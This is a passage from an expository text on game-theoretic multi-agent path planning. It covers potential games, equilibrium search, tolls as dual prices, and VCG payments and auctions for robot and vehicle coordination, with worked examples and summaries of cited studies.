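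This game still has a potential. When the delay in a place depends only on how many agents use it, the modeller can compute the potential by adding up the delays as if the agents had entered one after another. Two robots in the aisle contribute 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than the 6.5 for the plan with the detour. Unlike the social cost, the potential leaves out the extra time that the second robot imposes on the first.

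The same thing happens with the risk of a crash. Suppose each agent at the junction can enter the centre at time 1, 2 or 3, and a crash has a cost of 80 for each of them. They are certain to crash if they enter at the same time. If one enters one step after the other, the probability of a crash is 1%, which adds an expected cost of 0.8 to each agent. With a gap of two steps there is no risk. The table gives the plans in which the agents enter at different times and at least one enters at time 1.

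| Entry times (agent 1, agent 2) | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2, 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In the best plan, agent 2 leaves a safe gap of two steps. It would rather follow directly behind agent 1, because that saves it one unit of delay and adds only 0.8 to its own expected crash cost. Agent 1's expected crash cost also rises by 0.8. The equilibria are the plans in the second and third rows. The potential adds up the delays and counts the expected cost of a crash once, while the social cost counts it once for each agent. A planner that minimised the potential would still get an equilibrium from a single program, but it would be the plan with a social cost of 2.6, not the best one.

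*Path Planning Games* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2019) studies this conflict for robots whose motion is partly random. Each robot minimises *λTᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*Gᵢ*, where *Tᵢ* is the number of steps to its goal and *Gᵢ* is a measure of collision risk, so a smaller *λ* gives more weight to safety. A robot finds its best response by solving a mixed integer program in which binary variables mark its arrival and determine on which side it passes each other robot. Noise makes the robots' positions less certain over time, so the program keeps their expected positions apart by an extra margin, equal to a safety factor multiplied by the spread of the relative position. *Gᵢ* is minus the sum of these safety factors over all other robots and time steps.

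Li and Vorobeychik let the agents compute best responses in turn until none changed its plan, and compared the result with a joint program that minimises the sum of all the objectives. They used four scenarios: two robots exchanging ends of the field, two travelling side by side, two at a crossing, and three at a crossing. The robots were squares with 15-unit sides and could move up to 10 units per step in each direction.

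The sum of the robots' objectives in equilibrium was close to the optimum, but they generally arrived sooner than in the joint plan, and their safety measure was often much worse, most clearly in the two scenarios without a crossing. Li and Vorobeychik attribute this to each robot considering the harm a crash would do to itself but ignoring the harm to the robot it hits. When the robots could correct their course on the way, the equilibrium was usually closer to the joint plan.

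The experiment shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because the safety measure adds up the factors, and equal increases in a factor do not reduce the risk equally. Raising a factor from 0 to 1 lowers the bound on the probability of a collision from 50% to about 8%. Raising it from 2 to 3 improves the measure by the same amount but lowers the bound only from about 0.2% to 0.001%. A large gap in the measure may therefore correspond to many more crashes or hardly any more.

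### Letting agents plan in turn

In a potential game, agents can reach an equilibrium without solving a joint program. They start from a collision-free plan, and one agent at a time computes its best response while the others keep their paths. If an agent switches only when it gains at least *ε*, every switch lowers the potential by at least *ε*. The number of switches is then at most the difference between the starting and lowest potentials, divided by *ε*. When no agent can gain at least *ε* by switching, the plan is an equilibrium up to *ε*.

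On a grid, an agent finds its best response with one path search around the other agents' paths. A car with variable speed solves a small mixed integer program instead. In Fabiani and Grammatico's highway model, each car chooses a speed and a lane for each of the next few steps, with a penalty for deviating from the ones it prefers. The model enforces collision avoidance through driving rules. A car may close at most half of the free gap to the car ahead in one step, because otherwise the rear car might speed up while the front car slows down, with both relying on the same free space. A car must also signal before it changes lanes, and if two cars side by side signal to swap lanes, the one in the lower lane stays in its lane.

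With two cars, the method needed four updates of about 15 milliseconds each. With six cars it needed 18 updates of 56 milliseconds, and with nine cars it needed 27 updates of 69 milliseconds, about 1.9 seconds in total. Fabiani and Grammatico assume that the cars exchange their plans without delays or lost messages. They don't report how far the equilibria were from the best joint plan.

Käfer and colleagues use the same idea with a finer model of motion, based on graphs of convex sets. At its turn, a car finds the gaps that the other cars' current plans leave in each lane at each time step. Each gap is a vertex, and an edge leads from one gap to another if the car can get there within one step. The car's best response is a shortest path through this graph. The solver finds the path by solving a convex relaxation, which gives the exact best response if its solution contains no fractions.

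In one test, two cars merged from a lane that was ending onto a three-lane highway with four other cars. The method stopped after two rounds but took 297 seconds on a laptop to plan about nine seconds of driving. In 100 random set-ups with four cars on three lanes, the sum of the cars' costs fell from each round to the next, as it should in theory when best responses are exact. Käfer and colleagues report that the relaxation was very tight in all their simulations.

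Relaxations are not always tight, so Käfer and colleagues also offer a guarantee for inexact updates. They conclude that if no update misses the best response by more than a fixed error, eventually no car can gain more than that error by switching. Their proof has a gap because it assumes that the potential falls in every round. An inexact update can raise the potential by up to its error, so the other cars' errors can cancel out one car's improvement. Fabiani and Grammatico's rule that a car switches only for a minimum gain closes this gap. The cars then switch a finite number of times, and in the final plan no car can gain more than the minimum plus the error.

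Neither rule determines which equilibrium the cars reach. Käfer and colleagues note that it can depend on the starting plan and on the order of the updates. For example, if the two robots at the gates start with the wrong gates, no update by a single robot will help. A method that replans several agents together, such as the neighbourhood search in the previous section, can escape such an equilibrium.

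Meng, Huang and Ma (2024), in *A Universal Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Approach in Structured Roads*, measured the difference in traffic between solving a joint program for all cars and having the cars make best responses in turn. They place points along the lanes, and each car's program chooses a route through these points and the time it reaches each one. They ran ten tests in each of three scenarios.

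| Scenario | Cost, joint program | Cost, planning in turn | Time, joint program | Time, planning in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 7.8 | 11.0 | 8.9 s | 3.0 s |
| Roundabout | 34.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Intersection without signals | 41.9 | 44.5 | 69.1 s | 6.8 s |

Having the cars plan in turn raised the cost by 3% at the roundabout, 6% at the intersection and 41% in overtaking. Each car's cost depends only on its own motion, so the optimum of the joint program is also an equilibrium, and the only advantage of solving the game instead is speed. Meng and colleagues present the game as a way to ensure that no car has to make a sacrifice for the overall cost, but cars make sacrifices under both approaches. At the junction, one agent waits in every equilibrium.

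The order of the updates mattered most in overtaking. The average cost per car was 2.7 when the cars at the back planned first, and 2.0 when cars further ahead and slower cars had priority. At the roundabout and the intersection, the order made no difference to the cost. A bad order can also leave a car with no plan. Suppose a fast car approaches two slower ones that block both lanes. If the fast car plans first, it can neither pass nor brake in time, but if one of the slower cars plans first, that car can overtake the other and clear a lane. This can happen because the method may start from plans that collide. If the starting plans are collision-free, every car can at least keep its current path.

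### Searching for an equilibrium directly

Some games have no potential. Suppose a lorry saves one unit of fuel by driving in the same lane as a van, and the van loses one unit when the lorry is close behind. The van wants to change lanes whenever they share one, and the lorry wants to follow whenever they don't, so best responses cycle and no plan is an equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random, but two vehicles that draw their paths independently will sometimes draw paths that collide. Planners therefore look for pure equilibria, in which every agent follows one definite path.

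An integer programming game is a game in which each player solves an integer program whose objective depends on the other players' choices. In the form that Dragotto and Scatamacchia study, the constraints do not depend on those choices. The junction with the crash risk has this form because collisions there are penalised in the objective rather than forbidden by the constraints. Any agent may enter the centre at any time, so this version doesn't need the assumption that deviating agents respect the others' paths.

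Dragotto and Scatamacchia's algorithm, ZERO Regrets, finds the best pure equilibrium or proves that there is none. It first solves the joint program as if one owner controlled every player, then computes each player's best response to that plan. If a player would gain by switching to some strategy *q*, the algorithm adds a constraint that, in any plan, this player's cost must be no higher than it would be if the player switched to *q* and the others kept their strategies. Every equilibrium satisfies this constraint, since otherwise the player would switch. The algorithm then solves the joint program again with the new constraint.

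At the junction with the crash risk, the algorithm first finds the plan with entry times 1 and 3, which has a social cost of 2. Agent 2 would rather enter at time 2, so the algorithm adds a constraint that agent 2's cost must be no higher than if it entered at time 2, given agent 1's entry time. The remaining plan with the lowest social cost has entry times 1 and 2. Neither agent wants to change its entry time, so the algorithm stops with the best equilibrium, at a social cost of 2.6. The price of stability is therefore 1.3. The other equilibrium has a social cost of 4.6, so the price of anarchy is 2.3.

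If no plan satisfies the constraints, the game has no pure equilibrium. The algorithm can then look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than *ε* by deviating. For the lorry and the van, the smallest *ε* that works is 1, so in every plan at least one of them can gain 1 or more by deviating. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is harder in general than the NP-hard problems of path planning. Even to check one proposed plan, the solver must solve an integer program for each player.

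Forbidding collisions makes the search harder. The constraint in ZERO Regrets compares a player's cost with the cost of *q* for every choice the others might make, so *q* must be available whatever they choose. If collisions are forbidden, agent 2 can enter at time 2 when agent 1 enters at time 1, but not when agent 1 also enters at time 2. The constraint could then exclude an equilibrium.

*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2025) handles both kinds of game. The method minimises total regret, which is the sum over all players of the player's cost minus the cost of its best response. Total regret is never negative and is zero exactly when the plan is an equilibrium. The solver starts with a far too high upper bound on each best-response cost, so it underestimates the regret. It branches on fractional variables as usual and discards a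 branch if even the underestimate is positive. When it reaches a whole-number plan that is not an equilibrium, it adds a constraint that excludes this plan but no equilibrium. With shared constraints, it derives this constraint from the geometry of the region around the plan, which takes more work and needs further assumptions, such as linear costs and constraints.

The new method solved 52 of 56 randomly generated games within the time limit, and the earlier method solved 21. Each game had two or three players, each with two to five whole-number variables. Of the 52 solved games, 19 had no pure equilibrium, so at least a third of the 56 have none. Random games are weak evidence of how often this happens in traffic.

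The method works mainly on small games. In another test, two to four players chose items for a knapsack, and each item's value depended on what the others chose. The solver finished about 42% of the cases within an hour. When four players could take only whole items, it solved all 45 cases with five items but only one of 45 with 30 items. In the test closest to traffic, players sent indivisible flows through a network with limited capacity, while a central authority set prices on its edges. The solver finished 85% of the cases with two players and ten nodes, but only 2.5% of those with ten players and 20 nodes. It also proved that five of the 450 cases had no equilibrium. Exact path planners, whose agents interact only through collision constraints, handle far more agents.

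A general method is the wrong choice when the game has a potential. Duguet and colleagues also tested their solver on 1,260 potential games, in which players with separate objectives competed for a limited supply of items. It finished 34% of them within an hour. They point out that minimising the potential or letting the players respond in turn would probably be much faster, and report that a specialised algorithm by Hao and colleagues found an equilibrium in every game, in 0.066 seconds on average.

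With continuous variables, a game's only equilibrium may contain irrational numbers, which an algorithm that works with exact fractions can only approximate. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, 2026) constructs such games using only whole numbers and fractions as data. In one of them, a player's variable must equal 2 − 2√2 at equilibrium. This can happen if players' constraints depend on each other's choices, or if a player's cost contains the square of its own variables, as a penalty for hard acceleration often does. Paths on a grid are not affected, because every choice is a whole number. Vehicles with continuous speeds are also unaffected if their costs are linear and depend only on their own motion, because minimising the social cost is then a mixed integer linear program, which has an optimal solution in fractions if it has any optimal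 solution.

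## Can tolls on places and times replace orders?

At the junction, agent 2's only reason to give way is that agent 1 will be in the centre at time 1. A toll, a charge for occupying a given place at a given time, gives agent 2 a reason that does not depend on agent 1. Suppose any vehicle in the centre at time 1 must pay 2. Agent 1 would lose 3 by waiting a step, so it pays. Agent 2 would lose only 1, so it waits. They carry out the best joint plan without anyone telling them who goes first.

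### Which tolls work at the junction

| Toll on the centre at time 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Enters at time 1 | Enters at time 1 | They collide |
| Between 1 and 3 | Enters at time 1 | Waits one step | Best plan |
| Above 3 | Waits one step | Waits one step | They collide at time 2 |

At exactly 1 agent 2 doesn't mind which it does, and at exactly 3 the same is true of agent 1.

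A planner must know which agent is urgent to give an order, but to set a toll of 2 it needs to know only that one agent loses more than 2 by waiting and the other loses less. The planner still needs some idea of these losses, because if both agents lost 3 by waiting, both would pay the toll and collide.

The toll also deals with a weakness of the plain equilibrium, where agent 2 can save a step by pushing into the centre if agent 1 brakes whenever another vehicle cuts in. With a toll of 2, pushing in saves agent 2 one unit but costs it two, however agent 1 reacts. Agent 2's planned path is then the cheapest of all its paths, including those that would cause a collision. This requires someone to record who was in the centre and collect the money.

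A toll can also keep an agent from travelling at all. If arrival is worth 8 to agent 1, as in the first section, going first leaves it a surplus of 2. It would stay at home rather than pay 2.5, so only tolls between 1 and 2 work.

### Why dual values work as tolls

The range from 1 to 3 is also the range of dual values that a solver can return for the limit on the centre at time 1. More generally, if the LP relaxation of the path model has an optimal solution in whole numbers, the dual values of its collision limits are tolls that give no agent a reason to leave its planned path.

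At the optimum, no path has a negative reduced cost, and the paths in use have a reduced cost of zero. Apart from a constant for each agent, a path's reduced cost is the agent's own cost plus the tolls along the path, so each agent's planned path has the lowest total of the two. A toll is the dual value of a limit, which is zero when the limit is not fully used, so a place that nobody occupies has no toll. Economists call prices with these two properties market-clearing.

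If market-clearing tolls support a plan, no other collision-free plan has a lower social cost, which is the sum of the agents' own costs before tolls. Under such tolls, every agent takes its cheapest path including tolls, no paths collide, and a place is free at any time when nobody uses it. The agents together therefore pay every toll exactly once. In any other collision-free plan, they pay each toll at most once, so their total tolls are no higher. But each agent's own cost plus tolls is at least as high as before, so the agents' own costs must add up to at least as much as before.

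The worse order at the junction is an equilibrium without tolls, but no market-clearing toll supports it. The toll would have to be at least 3 to make agent 1 wait, but agent 2 would pay at most 1 to avoid its own delay.

Traffic engineers know the same result as a way to replace queues with tolls. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, describes a road network in which each road has a fixed capacity. Without tolls, drivers queue at the full roads, and in equilibrium the delay on each road equals the dual value of its capacity limit. If the road authority charges a toll equal in value to that delay, drivers choose the same routes and the queues disappear. The drivers bear the same burden, but the authority can refund the tolls, which it could not do with time lost in queues. If an agent's refund does not depend on its path, the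 refund does not change its incentives, so the social cost can leave tolls out.

### Three agents for whom no market-clearing toll exists

The road model treats traffic as a fluid that can split in any proportion, but an individual vehicle cannot be split. The three conflicting requests from the first section illustrate the problem. Suppose three cells, *a*, *b* and *c*, are each contested at one particular time. Agent 1's direct path needs *a* and *b*, agent 2's needs *b* and *c*, and agent 3's needs *c* and *a*. Each agent also has a private detour that costs 1 more than its direct path.

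As before, only one agent can go direct, so the best plan adds 2 to the cost of undisturbed trips. The relaxation sends half of each agent direct and adds only 1.5.

Suppose agent 1 goes direct. Nobody uses *c*, so its toll must be zero. Agent 2 takes its detour only if the toll on *b* is at least 1, and agent 3 only if the toll on *a* is at least 1. Agent 1 then has to pay at least 2 for its direct path, so it takes its detour as well. The same happens whichever agent goes direct. If all three take their detours, the tolls on all the cells must be zero, and everyone would rather go direct.

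The problem disappears if the planner may charge for a cell that nobody uses. It can set a toll of 2 on *c* and leave *a* and *b* free. Agent 1 goes direct and pays nothing. Agents 2 and 3 would each have to pay 2 to go direct, so they take their detours at a cost of 1. The toll on *c* keeps everyone out, so nobody pays it. A separate landlord for *c* would earn nothing at this price and would want to lower it, so the scheme needs a single authority that sets all the tolls and sticks to them.

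### When do tolls exist?

Market-clearing tolls exist exactly when the integrality gap is zero. *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 1997) proved this for markets in goods that cannot be divided. In path planning, each place at each time is one of the goods, and an agent needs all the goods along its path. The argument above about the lowest social cost proves one direction, because it applies equally to mixes of fractional paths. If market-clearing tolls support a plan, no fractional mix can have a lower social cost than that plan. With the three agents, the half-and-half mix has a social cost 0.5 lower than the best plan, so no market-clearing tolls exist.

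Tolls that a planner sets freely have to pass a weaker test. The planner cuts the capacity of every place at every time to what the plan uses, then solves the relaxation again. Suitable tolls exist exactly when the plan is an optimal solution to this new relaxation. In the three-agent example, the capacity of *c* falls to zero, so agents 2 and 3 cannot go direct, even fractionally. The plan is then optimal, and the dual values of the reduced limits are the tolls.

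Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, developed this approach for road users so small that no single one affects the traffic. They proved that tolls can bring about any minimal traffic pattern, meaning that every other pattern has more traffic on at least one road. Users may differ in how much they would pay to save a minute, but everyone on a road pays the same toll. Some older schemes charged each user according to their own value of time, which the road owner would have to know. The tolls can be impractically high. In one of the paper's examples, which concerns shared resources in general, tolls must grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

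*Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) extends the idea to traffic that moves through a network over time. Its tolls also vary over time, which makes them closer to a charge for a cell at one time step. Here too, tolls for a desired traffic pattern exist exactly when an associated optimisation problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and the proof involves raising tolls on roads that the pattern leaves unused. The two values agree, for example, when traffic from several origins heads for a single destination and the desired pattern lasts for a limited time.

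The relaxation in the test matters when vehicles cannot be split. *A Unified Framework for Pricing in Nonconvex Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Schwarz, 2023) gives an example in which tolls cannot bring about the only feasible plan. In it, two agents share eight places, each of which costs its user the same positive amount before tolls.

| | Planned places | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 or 1, 3, 7 |
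| Agent 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 8 or 1, 2, 5 |

Every other combination uses some place twice. Let the price of a place be its cost to the user plus its toll. Agent 1's two alternatives together contain places 1 to 4 once each, and places 6 and 7. If neither alternative has a lower price than the planned set, the total price of 6 and 7 must be at least that of 1 to 4. Agent 2's two alternatives together contain places 1 to 4 once each, and places 5 and 8. By the same reasoning, the total price of 1 to 4 must be at least that of 5 and 8 plus twice that of 6 and 7. Both conditions can hold only if places 5 to 8 each have a price of zero, but every place has a positive cost.

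The problem shows up in the relaxation, where taking a third of every option uses no place more than once and uses places 5 to 8 only two-thirds of the time, so it costs less than the plan. Because the example is a list of places rather than a map, it does not show how often this happens to real vehicles. Harks and Schwarz also prove that tolls exist for every minimal pattern if all agents start at the same point of a network, even if they have different goals. This result might suit robots that leave a common depot, but it assumes that any given place costs every agent the same, so it does not cover agents that differ in urgency.

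A planner that can charge for unused places can enforce bad plans as well as good ones. At the junction, it could charge 3.5 for the centre at time 1 and 3 for waiting in the north cell at time 1. Agent 2 then pays 3.5 to go straight through, because waiting would cost it 4. Agent 1 waits, because that costs it only 3. These tolls enforce the worse order, with a delay cost of 3.

### A toll on a group of moves

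The planner can also restore market-clearing prices by changing what it charges for. In the three-agent example, the cut that allows only one direct path closes the gap, and its dual value is 1. The planner therefore charges 1 for taking any of the three direct paths and nothing for using the cells. A market-clearing toll on a limit can be positive only if the limit is fully used, which is true here because one agent goes direct.

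This price leaves all three agents indifferent, because the direct path with the toll costs as much as the detour. All of them might go direct, or none. The toll must be exactly 1, since a lower toll would not keep two agents away and a higher one would not attract the third. Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2016), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, point out that the lowest market-clearing prices always leave some buyers indifferent, so buyers may still have to coordinate. The planner can avoid indifference at the junction by charging 2 instead of 1. It could also do so here if agent 1's detour cost 1.5 more than its direct path, because any toll between 1 and 1.5 would then work. With equal costs, someone still has to tell the agents which of them should go direct.

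An exact solver's other cuts also have dual values, which a planner can read as tolls on the moves in them. Some of the cuts that Lam and colleagues use apply to everyone, such as the one on swaps and waits in two neighbouring cells, so every agent would pay the same toll for the same move. Others apply only to two particular agents. The corridor cut, for example, covers one agent's crossings in one direction and another agent's in the opposite direction, so a third agent making the same move at the same time would not pay. Rival operators might well object to such tolls. If the solver still has to branch after adding its cuts, the gap remains, and the tolls on these groups of moves don't clear the market either. The planner could go further and put a price on each whole path, as some auctions do.

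### Prices and computational hardness

The three-agent example shows that market-clearing tolls sometimes don't exist. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's *Why Prices Need Algorithms* (2015) proves the same for many kinds of market without a special example for each. It shows that if such prices always exist in a kind of market, then finding the best allocation is not much harder than finding one buyer's best purchase at given prices.

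The proof uses the dual of the relaxation, which in path planning has one variable for each agent and one for each collision limit, but one constraint for every path. The ellipsoid method can solve such a program in polynomial time if a subroutine can find a violated constraint, and a search for each agent's cheapest path under the current tolls does this. If market-clearing tolls always existed, the relaxation would always have the same value as the best joint plan, so this method would find the lowest social cost in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, that is impossible when the best plan is NP-hard to find but each agent's own search is easy, as in Geft and Halperin's grids with three rows if each agent's cost is the distance it travels. Some of these grids must therefore have no market-clearing tolls.

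Market-clearing prices always exist if every buyer wants only one item, but they may not exist if buyers want pairs, as the three agents do. Adding prices for pairs, the same for every buyer, can help, and a price of 1 for each pair works in the three-agent example. But Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that no such scheme can work in every case if NP ⊄ coNP. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP and roughly means that some hard problems have no short proof that the answer is "no".

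### Tolls when agents slow one another down

Tolls have a second use when agents' costs depend on one another, because the best plan may then not be an equilibrium. In the earlier aisle example, the best plan sends one robot through the aisle, which takes two minutes alone, and the other on a detour of four and a half minutes. The second robot would rather join the first in the aisle, where both would then need four minutes. A toll on the aisle worth more than half a minute makes the detour better for the second robot, and the first still prefers the aisle as long as the toll is below two and a half minutes.

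At a toll of 2.5, each robot's travel time and toll add up to 4.5, whichever route it uses. Fotakis and Spirakis study tolls of this kind for traffic that cannot be split in *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*. The textbook toll is the marginal cost, the extra delay that one more user causes the others, but it can fail to produce the best plan for such traffic even in simple cases. Harks and Schwarz show that tolls that work for agents that take current delays as given also work for agents that account for the delay their own arrival would add. The reverse is not true. For example, a toll of 1 keeps the second robot out of the aisle only if the robot accounts for needing four minutes there instead of two.

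The junction with a crash risk is similar. Agent 2 should enter at time 3 but gains 0.2 by entering at time 2, so any toll above 0.2 on the centre at time 2 removes this gain. But the worse order, in which agent 1 follows directly behind agent 2, can still be an equilibrium. If the planner charges 2.5 at time 1 and 0.5 at time 2, agent 2 no longer wants to go first, and the best plan becomes the only equilibrium in which each agent picks one definite time.

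### Tolls for agents that ignore one another

Bnaya and colleagues designed tolls for agents with much less foresight. These agents know every toll but plan as if no other agents existed. Bnaya and colleagues consider it unreasonable to ignore what the agents pay, so their planner tries to minimise travel costs and tolls together.

In their small example, three agents have shortest paths through the same cell. Those paths have a total length of 8, and waiting adds 1 for one agent and 2 for another, bringing the total to 11. The planner puts a toll of 3 on two edges at the first step. Two agents then take detours that are each one step longer, for a total of 10. Like the toll on *c*, these tolls change the agents' choices without anyone paying them.

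The general method repeats three steps:

1. Predict each agent's cheapest paths under the current tolls.
2. Find the places and times at which the predicted paths collide.
3. Add tolls to resolve these collisions, then return to step 1. Stop when no collisions remain.

The exhaustive version considers all of an agent's cheapest paths. It calculates how much more the next-cheapest path costs and tries to raise the cost of the current ones by exactly that amount, so that the agent finds them all equally good. With a larger toll, the agent would no longer consider the old paths, which might rule out a collision-free combination. A small linear program finds the lowest tolls that produce the increase, using the smallest difference among the agents. The method stops when the agents' cheapest paths include at least one collision-free combination, but nothing makes the agents choose it. The method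 also has to compare every combination of paths, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

A faster version picks one of each agent's cheapest paths at random and remembers the collisions from earlier rounds. To set the tolls, it draws 50 random sets of values between 0 and 1, simulates how the agents would behave under each, and keeps the best set.

Bnaya and colleagues tried putting the toll on the contested cell, so that any agent using it pays, and on one of the moves into the cell, so that only an agent coming from that side pays. Suppose two agents want the same cell, and one of them could go straight to its goal for one unit more. If the toll is on that agent's move into the cell, the agent goes straight to its goal and the other passes without a toll. But the method picks the move at random, and if it picks the wrong one, the collision may remain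 and the method needs more rounds.

On three-by-three grids with two to five agents, every method lowered the total of travel and tolls compared with no tolls, except a version of the exhaustive method that looked at only one path for each agent. The full exhaustive method and the random one came close to the best coordinated plan. Tolls on contested cells were generally much higher than tolls on the moves leading into them. With four agents, the cell tolls added up to 145.8 and the move tolls to 10.4. With five agents, the sums were 90.9 and 53.6. These sums include every toll on the list, most of which an agent may never pay.

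On larger maps, the exhaustive method and the search for the best coordinated plan were both too slow to run, so the experiments show only an improvement over having no tolls. On 50 by 50 grids with a fifth of the cells blocked, 20 agents started and ended in narrow places close to one another. Every method considerably reduced the total of travel and tolls. Tolls on contested cells gave the shortest travel, but tolls on the moves leading into them gave the lowest total, because agents paid less. On a map from a computer game, ten agents paid very little in tolls, and most of the gain came from their choosing less crowded routes.

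Bnaya and colleagues had to assume that the planner knows every start, goal and travel cost, and can predict how agents will behave when they meet. They also had to assume that every agent knows all the tolls in advance and treats one unit of toll as equal to one unit of travel. The planner's prediction may be wrong for a driver who expects others to avoid a toll road, or for an operator whose delivery is more urgent than the planner thinks.

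If the planner has to ask operators for their costs, tolls create a new reason to misreport. Agent 2 could gain by exaggerating its delay cost when priority was free, but under a toll agent 1 can gain by understating its own. Suppose the planner charges the midpoint of the range of tolls that work. If agent 1 truthfully reports a delay cost of 3, the range runs from 1 to 3, so it goes first and pays 2. If it reports 1.2, it still goes first, but the range runs from 1 to 1.2 and it pays only 1.1.

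## How can agents be led to report their true costs?

When priority is free, an agent can gain by exaggerating its cost. At the junction, agent 2 goes first if it reports a delay cost of 5 instead of 1. This lowers its own cost by one unit and raises agent 1's by three. Tolls calculated from the reports create the opposite incentive, because agent 1 can pay less by understating its cost.

The standard method is to charge each agent for the cost its presence imposes on the others, calculated from the others' reports. This charge is called the VCG payment, after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

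| Agent 2 reports | Goes first | Agent 1: delay + payment | Agent 2: delay + payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | Agent 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 5 (false) | Agent 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

When both are honest, agent 1 pays 1, because agent 2 would not have to wait if agent 1 were absent. If agent 2 lies, it pays 3 to save 1. Agent 1 has no reason to understate its cost either. If it reports 1.2 instead of 3, it still pays 1, since the payment depends only on agent 2's report. If it reports less than 1, it has to wait and loses 3.

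### The payment and why it works

Let *Cⱼ*(*d*) be the true cost of joint plan *d* to agent *j*, and *Ĉⱼ*(*d*) the cost according to its report. Let *d*\* be the plan with the lowest total reported cost, and *d*\*₋ᵢ the best plan for the other agents if agent *i* is absent. Agent *i* pays

*pᵢ* = Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Ĉⱼ*(*d*\*) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Ĉⱼ*(*d*\*₋ᵢ).

Its own cost and its payment together come to

[*Cᵢ*(*d*\*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Ĉⱼ*(*d*\*)] − Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Ĉⱼ*(*d*\*₋ᵢ).

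Agent *i* cannot influence the last sum, because that sum comes from a plan made without the agent. The bracket is the social cost of the chosen plan, calculated with agent *i*'s true cost and the others' reports. If agent *i* reports truthfully, the solver minimises this total, so no false report can lower it. This holds whether or not the other agents are honest.

The planner has to solve one program for the plan and one more with each agent removed, which makes 51 programs for 50 agents. Friedrich and colleagues point out that these can run in parallel. The planner can skip the program without agent *i* if every other agent already has its shortest path, because removing agent *i* cannot help them and its payment is therefore zero.

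VCG payments exist even when market-clearing tolls do not. In the earlier example with three conflicting requests, one agent goes direct and the other two take detours that cost 1 each. Without the first agent, one of the other two could go direct, so the first agent pays 1. The other two pay nothing.

The payments also apply when the best plan keeps an agent at home. In an earlier example, arrival was worth 6.5 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2, and the best plan kept agent 1 at home. Agent 2 pays 0.5, the surplus that agent 1 would have had alone. In general, an agent's surplus after payment is the total welfare with it minus the total without it. This is never negative if the planner may leave any agent at home, so honest agents lose nothing by taking part. But agent 1 gets none of the 0.5, and someone must still stop it from driving into the junction.

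### Auctions for whole paths

*Multi-Agent Pathfinding as a Combinatorial Auction* (Amir, Sharon and Stern, 2015) treats every cell at every time step as an item for sale. A path is a bundle of these items, and agents bid for bundles. This lets agents express more than a cost per step, but it also gives them more ways to lie. In one example, robot 1 can go through cell X at a cost of 2.5 or through Y at 2, and robot 2 can go through Y at 2 or through Z at 2.7. The best plan sends robot 1 through X and robot 2 through Y, for a total of 4.5. Robot 1 can get Y by claiming that the route through X costs 5. That would save it 0.5, but a VCG auction would charge it 0.7, the extra cost to robot 2 of going through Z.

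The auctioneer has to decide which bids to accept, which is called winner determination. This is the path model again. With *λₚ* = 1 if the auctioneer accepts the bid *bₚ* on path *p*, the program is to maximise Σₚ *bₚλₚ*, with at most one path for each agent and at most one agent for each cell and time. (To rule out swaps as well, the auction needs an item for each pair of neighbouring cells at each step.)

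In a sealed-bid auction, every agent would have to price every path in advance. Amir and colleagues instead use iBundle, an auction in rounds designed by the computer scientist David Parkes. In each round, an agent bids on all the paths for which its own cost plus the current price is lowest. The auctioneer provisionally accepts the compatible bids that bring in the most revenue, and prefers to serve more agents if there is a tie. It then raises the prices of the paths that the unserved agents wanted. At the junction, with price steps of 1, the auction takes three rounds:

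1. All prices are zero, and both agents bid on their direct paths. The auctioneer can accept only one bid, say agent 1's. The price of agent 2's direct path rises to 1.
2. Agent 2 now finds the direct path and waiting equally good, so it bids 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The auctioneer earns most by accepting the bid of 1, which leaves agent 1 without a path. The price of agent 1's direct path rises to 1.
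3. Agent 1 bids 1, because waiting would cost it 3. The auctioneer can now earn 1 from either agent's direct path, but only agent 1's leaves room for the other agent. Agent 1 goes first and pays 1, and agent 2 waits and pays nothing.

The result matches the VCG payments, and agent 1 never had to reveal that its delay cost was 3.

In open space, an agent may have to bid on thousands of equally good paths. The auction represents them with a decision diagram, a graph with one node for each cell and time that the paths use. An agent that must go ten cells right and ten down has 184,756 shortest paths, but its diagram has only 121 nodes. The auctioneer can change the price of a whole diagram at once, though it still has to search the diagrams for paths that don't collide.

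iBundle finds the plan with the lowest social cost if the price steps are small enough and the agents bid as described. The basic version is proven strategyproof only in some scenarios, and Amir and colleagues refer to an extended version for the general case. The result they cite in favour of bidding this way also assumes that the other agents do the same. In a sealed-bid VCG auction, honesty is best whatever the others do.

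The same researchers measured the auction's speed in a technical report, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Combinatorial Auction* (2014), giving each method five minutes per case. On a three-by-three grid with eight agents, which leaves one empty cell, iBundle solved 75% of the cases. CBS solved 44%, and a third exact method, increasing cost tree search, solved 81%. With 30 agents on two large maps from a computer game, iBundle solved 94% and 82%.

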